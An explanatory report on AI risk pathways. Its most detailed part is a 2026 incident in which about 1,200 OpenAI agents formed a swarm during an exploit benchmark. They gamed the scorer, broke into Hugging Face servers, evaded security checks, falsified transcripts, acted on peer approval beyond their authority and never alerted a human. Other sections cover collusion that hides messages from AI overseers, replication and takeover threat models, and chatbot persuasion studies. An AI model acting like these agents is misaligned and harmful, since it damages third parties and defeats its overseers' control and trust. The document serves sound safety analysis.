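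Public models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but did badly on some that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

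Data from OpenAI and Google also supports this doubt. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what the two companies had published about AI in their own research. An extrapolation to September 1 implied that the best AI could finish 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9, so the extrapolation was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Comparing the same models on both measures narrows the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

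Naam's evidence comes almost entirely from companies other than Anthropic, and Anthropic may be ahead of them. The evidence also doesn't contradict METR as directly as the title suggests. A researcher who hands AI fifty small jobs a day and checks each one could work much faster even if the AI fails at most jobs that would take a person a whole day. Short horizons are better evidence against full automation, where nobody would divide up the work and catch the failures.

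### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Davidson warns against merging the claim that AI will soon automate AI research with the claim that progress will keep accelerating after it does. METR's findings greatly changed his view of when automation will happen and moderately changed his view of whether progress will keep accelerating afterward.

The argument for expecting recursive self-improvement sooner is that AI is already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than Davidson had expected.

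An explosion requires a complete loop in which a better model supplies more research labour, the labour produces more effective research, and the research produces a better model. Davidson now thinks the link from better models to more labour is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index increased labour more than he would have predicted. He changed his view of the link from labour to effective research only slightly, because the doubling at Anthropic is consistent with the moderate compute bottlenecks described in the previous section. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if training runs stopped growing.

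Davidson thinks the last link looks a bit stronger because some recent progress seems to have needed less effort than before. He adds that people who doubt AI's role in the speed-up can't dismiss the evidence altogether. If AI didn't supply the extra labour, the same research effort must be producing more progress, unless other inputs such as hiring or computers for experiments also grew faster. Tadepalli argues that the supply of computers for experiments did grow faster.

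### When it might happen

The shortest forecasts extend the recent trend. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is the part of Davidson's loop with the least evidence.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used several methods to estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

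| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their own model of AI progress, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research judgement, with no further acceleration | July to September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters in the group now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The second row of the table is the most telling because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But the methods share much of their evidence, and several rely on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among four independent sources would. Lifland and colleagues also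 admit that METR's estimate surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had given less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress this much by November. After an error that large, updating the model's starting point may not be enough to fix it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Mathematics is a useful but incomplete analogy for AI research, since a computer can't check a choice of research direction the way it can check a proof.

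In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their headline dates imply. A 20% chance within about two years is large for an event of this kind, and a government that believed it would have no reason to wait until 2040 to act.

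Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), disagree with the others about what the dates mean. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A bank might have a model able to run its lending in 2027 and still spend years deciding who is liable for the model's mistakes, retraining staff and satisfying regulators. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and METR's November tests support this.

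Their argument is strong for banks and hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which have already handed most of their programming to AI and need nobody's permission to use a new model internally. Institutions could therefore slow the economic effects of AI without slowing the research loop much. They would offer less protection against a pathway that begins inside a lab, such as a misaligned model that helps train its successor.

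These positions predict different things over the next few years:

| Position | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Cotra's extrapolation | Progress rises to three or four times the old rate during 2027 without faster growth in computing power |
| AI Futures Project | AI starts to choose research directions and train models well without people, and companies stop needing human researchers |
| Patel | The gains in mathematics carry over to open-ended work, for example in AI-designed tests that METR's staff want to use |
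| Erdil | The pace stays near double through 2028 despite far more AI labour, or rises only when companies add computers |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Models pass ever harder tests while most organisations change slowly and keep people in charge of important decisions |

The results may be hard to interpret at first. If progress continued at twice the old rate, 2027 would bring two years' worth of progress. If the pace doubled again over the year, 2027 would bring almost three years' worth, and METR's present interval is wide enough to cover most of that difference. Repeated assessments with the same method would help more than another single estimate, especially if Anthropic published how much computing power it uses for experiments. A deliberate slowdown would also leave the shortest forecasts untested, since the AI Futures Project assumes there won't be one.

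## Swarms of autonomous agents

A company that automates its research will run thousands of agents at once, and they may start working together in ways nobody planned. An agent swarm is a group of agents that coordinate without a person directing each one. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents the company had meant to keep apart formed a swarm, and some 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The incident is the best evidence so far about this pathway, but it covers only the early steps.

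### What counts as a swarm

The members of a swarm work out among themselves who does what, which separates it from three similar things.

| | Who decides what each member does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Single misaligned agent | The agent | Ending its run |
| Botnet, a network of hijacked computers | A human operator, whose commands the machines carry out mechanically | Cutting the machines off from the operator |
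| Company's team of agents | The company, which chooses the task, the members and how they communicate | Ending the task |
| Swarm | The members | Ending every run and removing whatever the members have left for others to use |

A swarm can be hard to distinguish from a company's team of agents, because a team may also work without a person directing each agent. The important difference is whether the company or the agents themselves set up the cooperation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company deploys teams whose members communicate through an approved tool while working on the same task. If agents from two such teams found each other and began trading help on different tasks, they would become a swarm.

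Someone who launches a thousand fake personas or hacking agents and picks their targets is misusing AI, even if the agents work out the details among themselves.

### What numbers add

A safeguard that stops 99.5% of agents acting separately may stop none of a swarm whose members share what they find. If a thousand agents each have an independent 0.5% chance of getting around the safeguard, five succeed on average, and there is a 99.3% chance that at least one does. Once a successful agent shares its method, the rest can get through too.

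Agents in a swarm can also divide the work. One can look for weaknesses while another keeps track of what the group has tried. Each agent can use only a limited amount of computing before its run ends, so dividing a problem lets the group take on work too large for any one agent.

The group can also continue after an individual agent's run ends, because other agents can work from any notes it left somewhere accessible. Shutting down one agent at a time may therefore achieve little.

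Adding agents adds less variety than one might expect, however, because they are often copies of one model and make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a piece of work, and each misses a certain kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it 0.1% of the time, but if they were copies that always made the same errors, all three would miss it 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. Shared mistakes can also work against a swarm. If the thousand agents in the first example all tried the same thing, the chance that any of them got through would be much closer to 0.5% than to 99.3%.

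### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one of the paper's experiments, two models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

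Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach one outcome although another would have helped at least one of them and hurt none. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which language models share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. In a separate war game, agents ran eight imaginary nations, and all five models tested escalated in some way even though peaceful options were available.

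Collusion is unwanted cooperation. In 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted their prices in response to competitors and other data. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. A program rewarded for profit can learn to avoid price wars, which reduce profit, without being instructed to fix prices.

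The distinction matters because more capable AI should reduce miscoordination, as models get better at communicating and predicting one another, but could worsen conflict and collusion. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't solve conflict, since two perfectly loyal agents can still fight if their users compete for the same thing.

Collusion is a particular problem for AI safety because many proposed safeguards use one AI system to check another, and these safeguards fail if the two systems collude. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. GPT-2, a much older model, showed no such ability. Both are now many generations behind the best models.

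### How the Hugging Face swarm formed

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. The agents that attacked it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must use one particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

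The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. Statements about what agents "believed" or "wanted" are based on that reasoning.

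Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

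About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Similar messaging had first appeared during training in May. OpenAI believes the models learned to cooperate in approved teams and then kept doing so in settings where they were supposed to work alone.

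The swarm quickly became organised. About ten hours after the first message, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board, and the agent that had started the board gave the newcomer its notes. The successor became an important coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment, objecting to a plan and telling others to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

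Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help the others. Recruiters looked for agents whose budgets had almost run out and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises.

Coordination often failed too. Agents ignored requests to pause, interfered with one another's work and acted on theories that turned out to be wrong. One agent asked for objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for replies, then went ahead.

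### Why the agents attacked

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects early accounts, including its author's own, that said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

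Most of the swarm's later work therefore went into making cheating look legitimate, and the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. Many had more than one motive. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

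The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the agents could have earned full marks without attacking anyone. This was a correlated error, since hundreds of copies of the same model accepted the same false assumption and the message board helped spread it.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, more than 90% took part. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

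A few agents refused to join, and some that did take part objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the plan as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. But Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

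### Detection and damage

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system whose underlying model the company could not identify. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI monitoring, then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security alert inside OpenAI led its staff to the agents. The staff connected the two cases on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

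Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, another alert on June 27 led security staff to the same kind of behaviour, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, although the leaders of the response did not yet understand how important the agents' messaging was.

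In other settings, OpenAI used software to monitor its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not do so for these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and other credentials, along with a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets. The agents also misused a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. Between July 13 and July 19, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own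 research clusters. These breaches were serious, but nothing in either company's account approaches even California's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact confidential details. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although every falsification the investigators found was a small test. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them, since copies of the model had taken part in the attack. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the claims about motive.

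### Other incidents in 2026

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes two other major incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another with tasks. Some of them posed as its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

The other incident happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. An agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. The agent also sent messages to real people outside the project.

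The wiki shows that the Hugging Face swarm was not an isolated case, but both groups consisted of OpenAI agents, so they may partly reflect how that company trains its models. Cheating is more widespread. Platformer reports that in a recent study by the institute, every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. In the institute's own incident, a single agent posed as several people, so investigators can't assume that each account in a coordinated group belongs to a different agent.

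### From coordination to independence

A developer can stop a swarm that runs on the developer's computers by switching them off. This wouldn't work against independent replication, a threat model in which an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and keeps itself running there. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the files that contain a trained model), find powerful enough hardware, pay for or steal the use of it, and create new copies as fast as defenders removed old ones.

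As a simple example, suppose each copy creates a new one every eight days. If defenders take ten days to find and remove a copy, each produces 1.25 successors on average, and 100 copies become about 930 after ten generations. If defenders take five days, each produces 0.625, and about one copy is left after ten generations. Defenders could therefore eliminate the copies without finding them all at once, as long as they consistently removed each one in less than eight days.

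A rogue internal deployment, in which copies of a model run secretly on the developer's own computers, would be easier to start. The weights and hardware are already there, and the developer would be paying for the electricity.

The incidents of 2026 show that agents can coordinate without instructions to do so. The evidence for the further steps is much weaker.

**Lasting independence.** The Hugging Face swarm was active for about five days. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, probably because some outside process had ended their runs, and the attack then faded. But on July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting hidden deployment at OpenAI, or even a model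 that copied its own weights out of the company, though he doubts that either happened. The outside investigators could not settle the question because their investigation didn't cover events after July 13.

The agents depended on computing that OpenAI provided. They also took over other companies' machines, a step towards acquiring resources of their own, but used them to run commands and store data. Neither company has reported that a copy of the model ran on those machines. The agents lost most of this access once Hugging Face locked them out.

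**Resistance to shutdown.** When their access to Hugging Face failed, some agents assumed the service was overloaded and waited, and another told the board that its route had closed. Agents often evaded automatic security checks that blocked their next step but rarely wrote about hiding from people. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by July 25, and its account of the shutdown mentions no attempt by agents to prevent it.

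The agents' replacement of their message board does look like resistance, but it doesn't show that they were defending themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had shut down the agents' messaging in early July and that they "proved to be persistent" and built a replacement. OpenAI later said that its repairs had erased the old board only as a side effect. The agent that started the main July board seems to have got the idea while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI adds that the model had been in training while earlier boards existed, so it may have learned the habit there. A habit that returns after every clean-up is still a serious problem.

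The agents that risked their own runs are evidence against a strong drive for individual survival. But a swarm whose members readily give up their runs for one another may be harder to stop than one in which each agent protects itself.

### Two routes to catastrophe

A swarm could cause a disaster without becoming independent. It would need to coordinate, reach an important system and disrupt it before anyone noticed. The July swarm coordinated, and OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the next target might be a bank or a hospital. Even a swarm trying only to get a better test score could shut down a hospital's computers if they were in the way. But the July agents mostly read and copied data, and at least one decided not to restart or delete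 Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a swarm would cause widespread disruption.

The route to permanent loss of control is longer. Cotra, one of the three investigators, describes it in a post that Platformer quotes. Agents first establish a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They bring newer and more capable models into the swarm, try to make those models loyal to it, and weaken the company's monitoring. The newer models then protect and expand the deployment. Recursive self-improvement poses the same danger of corrupted successors, but from a single model instead of a swarm. The result would be an existential catastrophe only if the swarm also gained lasting power over the world outside the company.

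### A major warning or a cheated test?

Cotra regards the incident as a major warning, and wrote in the same post that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", through a takeover of the AI company. The figure describes how far agents' behaviour has moved towards what a takeover would require, not the probability of one. Cotra argued in August that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment, and that frontier agents would probably be capable of establishing one within six months.

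OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". Jack Clark of Anthropic worries most about the cooperation, because AI systems may coordinate better and faster than people.

Others object to the way people describe such incidents. Techdirt calls "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures the real issues. On this view, the agents were doing what their training had rewarded. Researchers have long known about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Here it happened with stronger models and an impossible test. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the attacker's techniques were familiar and only its speed and autonomy were new. By contrast, the AI researcher David Krueger had argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) four months before the attack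 that rogue agents are already a real danger, because an agent could do anything a person can do on a computer.

The objection is right about motive, since nothing in the published reasoning suggests that the agents hated people or wanted freedom, and most of their effort went into a scorer that didn't work as they thought. But misalignment doesn't require hostility, and the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same whatever the motive. Gaming a test also explains the start of the incident better than its later stages. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information because these might be useful to the group. A swarm with a more dangerous aim would seek the same kinds of resources.

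Treating the incident as reward hacking suggests practical remedies. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Even with that improvement, a company that runs tens of thousands of agents could have a few that break out, and those few may be enough to cause harm if they can share what they find.

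## Automated persuasion

Automated persuasion is the use of AI to change many people's beliefs or behaviour with little human labour per person. It causes harm through what people do once persuaded, whereas the agents in the previous section caused harm by breaking into computers. In written conversation, AI now persuades strangers better than champion debaters. But in the most realistic trial so far, a chatbot that quietly argued for one side over eight weeks changed the position of only about 10 in every 1,000 people.

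### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and misinformation

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define persuasion as changing someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. This covers honest argument as well as trickery. Three other terms describe what can be wrong with a message or with the way it works:

- **Manipulation** is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to weigh reasons, for example by exploiting panic or by hiding who is speaking and why.
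- **Deception** is deliberately causing someone to believe something false. A deceiver can do this using only true statements.
- **Misinformation** is false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false.

A true but one-sided message written for one person shows how these can differ. Suppose a campaign wants to stop a town from replacing its small hospital with a larger one further away. Its AI system has information that a voter called Dana has a father with heart disease. It tells Dana that the ambulance journey would take 20 minutes longer and that delay is dangerous in a heart attack. Both statements are true, but the message leaves out that the new hospital would have heart surgeons, which the old one lacks.

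If the message changes Dana's view, it is persuasion. It isn't misinformation, because nothing in it is false. It is still deception if the campaigners think the surgeons would make Dana's father safer and use true statements to lead Dana to the opposite conclusion. If they believe the longer journey matters more, they are only arguing their case.

Tailoring alone doesn't make the message manipulative, since a good doctor also picks the facts that matter to the patient. It would be manipulative to send it on a night when Dana's father is seriously ill and Dana is too frightened to check it, or to send it through an assistant that Dana takes to be neutral. People discount what a lawyer says because they expect a lawyer to argue one side, but Dana would have no reason to discount what the assistant says.

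Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people the same question before and after a conversation. Manipulation and deception are much harder to measure because they depend on intentions and on how the influence works, so nearly all the evidence below is about persuasion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in total. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The effect is the difference between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

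The average effect was 9.4 points. Some changes to the models mattered much more than others.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
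| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values, as some theories of persuasion recommend, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

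This reduced accuracy. Across all the experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With every setting chosen for maximum effect, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

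The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," says David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A chatbot that made only true claims might be just as persuasive, so fact-checking might do little to reduce its influence.

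The row about draft replies is the most worrying for misuse. The technique raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so the safeguards large developers put on their own products would not prevent its use.

### Does personal information help?

Popular accounts of AI persuasion often assume that its power comes from information about the target. The main experiment behind this idea, by Salvi and colleagues, involved 900 people in 600 short online debates. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and half of the opponents received facts about the participant such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 1.81 times as high as when the opponent was a person without them. Put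 another way, when GPT-4 with these facts and a human without them were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81).

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error in the original paper, which had also reported that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In the corrected analysis, the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data persuaded better than people did, but not that the data was the reason.

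*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The gain of 0.4 points in the table above is tiny. But all these tests used only a handful of facts about strangers. An assistant that had handled someone's work, money and family troubles for years would know far more about them, so these results are weak evidence about how well it could persuade them.

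### AI against champions and professionals

In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

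Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of almost 300 words at once. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, so it may not carry over to spoken conversation, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

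AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. However, the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that make people act.

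When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

### How many people change their position?

The same 10-point average shift can occur whether many people changed sides or none did. Everyone might have moved from 60 to 70, which changes nobody's vote, or a tenth of the group might have moved from 0 to 100. To count how many people changed sides, researchers have to ask a question with a definite answer.

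In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI models changed how people intended to vote before three national elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After talking with the model that supported Harris, 21 more people in every 1,000 said they would vote for her. The model that supported Trump gained him 14 in every 1,000. These are net figures, so a few more people may have switched to each candidate while others switched away.

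The gains were larger in Canada, at 50 per 1,000 for Mark Carney and 72 for Pierre Poilievre. When the model had to argue for Poilievre without facts or evidence, the gain fell to 25. In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) say that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, or fewer than 10 people in 1,000. They also report that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted a month.

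A campaign's gain depends on more than these figures:

net gain = people reached × share who change × share who stay changed − rivals' gain

Suppose a campaign for Harris persuades 50,000 people in an electorate of a million to have such a conversation. Of these, 1,050 change their vote. If these changes fade as the changes in preference did, 350 remain a month later. If Trump's campaign reaches another 50,000 people, it gains 700 votes at first and about 230 after a month. Harris's net gain is then 350 votes at first and about 120 after a month. This could decide a very close election, especially if the conversations took place just before it, but it would not change the result of most elections.

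The 5% is the least certain number in this example. Researchers paid their participants to talk about politics, while people outside an experiment can end the conversation. The participants in the voting experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants used the assistant normally for four weeks and were then randomly assigned to three groups. The first kept the ordinary assistant. The second had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally.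 The third used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or a twentieth of a point. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 210 people in every 1,000, while the hidden persuasion shifted 10. The shift of 10 could easily be due to chance, but the small effect on the broader scale is probably real.

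Both models moved opinions strongly in a separate test in which people had to discuss basic income, so they were capable enough. But the assistant had few chances to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. With the hidden instructions, the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 for the people who were reached, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also seemed to fade quickly,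 since it was larger among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, although that comparison was not randomised.

Pushing harder risks putting users off and drawing public attention. Even with this restrained approach, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to recommend it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and it quickly became a public scandal. Warnings may also help. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short notice saying chatbots can have instructions to persuade gave some protection.

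Velez and colleagues' trial is the best evidence that laboratory results overstate the danger from a chatbot in everyday use. It doesn't set an upper limit on that danger, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, and the 2025 experiments suggest that such training can matter more than a model's size. But real users talk about politics even less than the participants did. In one week in September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

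### Long relationships and invented crowds

People may trust an assistant they have used for years more than a stranger in an experiment. Velez and colleagues' trial partly tests this. Participants' trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the first four weeks. Those who trusted it seemed to change their views more, but the difference could be due to chance. The persuasive effect also did not clearly grow over the eight weeks.

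Using a chatbot for twelve weeks to plan trips and check facts is still very different from having one as a companion for years. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening gives it many more chances to persuade them, and may care about its approval. In a long relationship, it also matters less if an argument's effect fades, because the chatbot can repeat the argument. None of the experiments described here covers such a relationship, so the risk could be much larger than they suggest, or no larger.

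AI could also persuade people by simulating a crowd. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of swarms of AI agents that pose as people and adapt to the communities they enter. Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easier to spot. AI personas could each have a history, a writing style and friendships, and could coordinate in the ways the previous section described.

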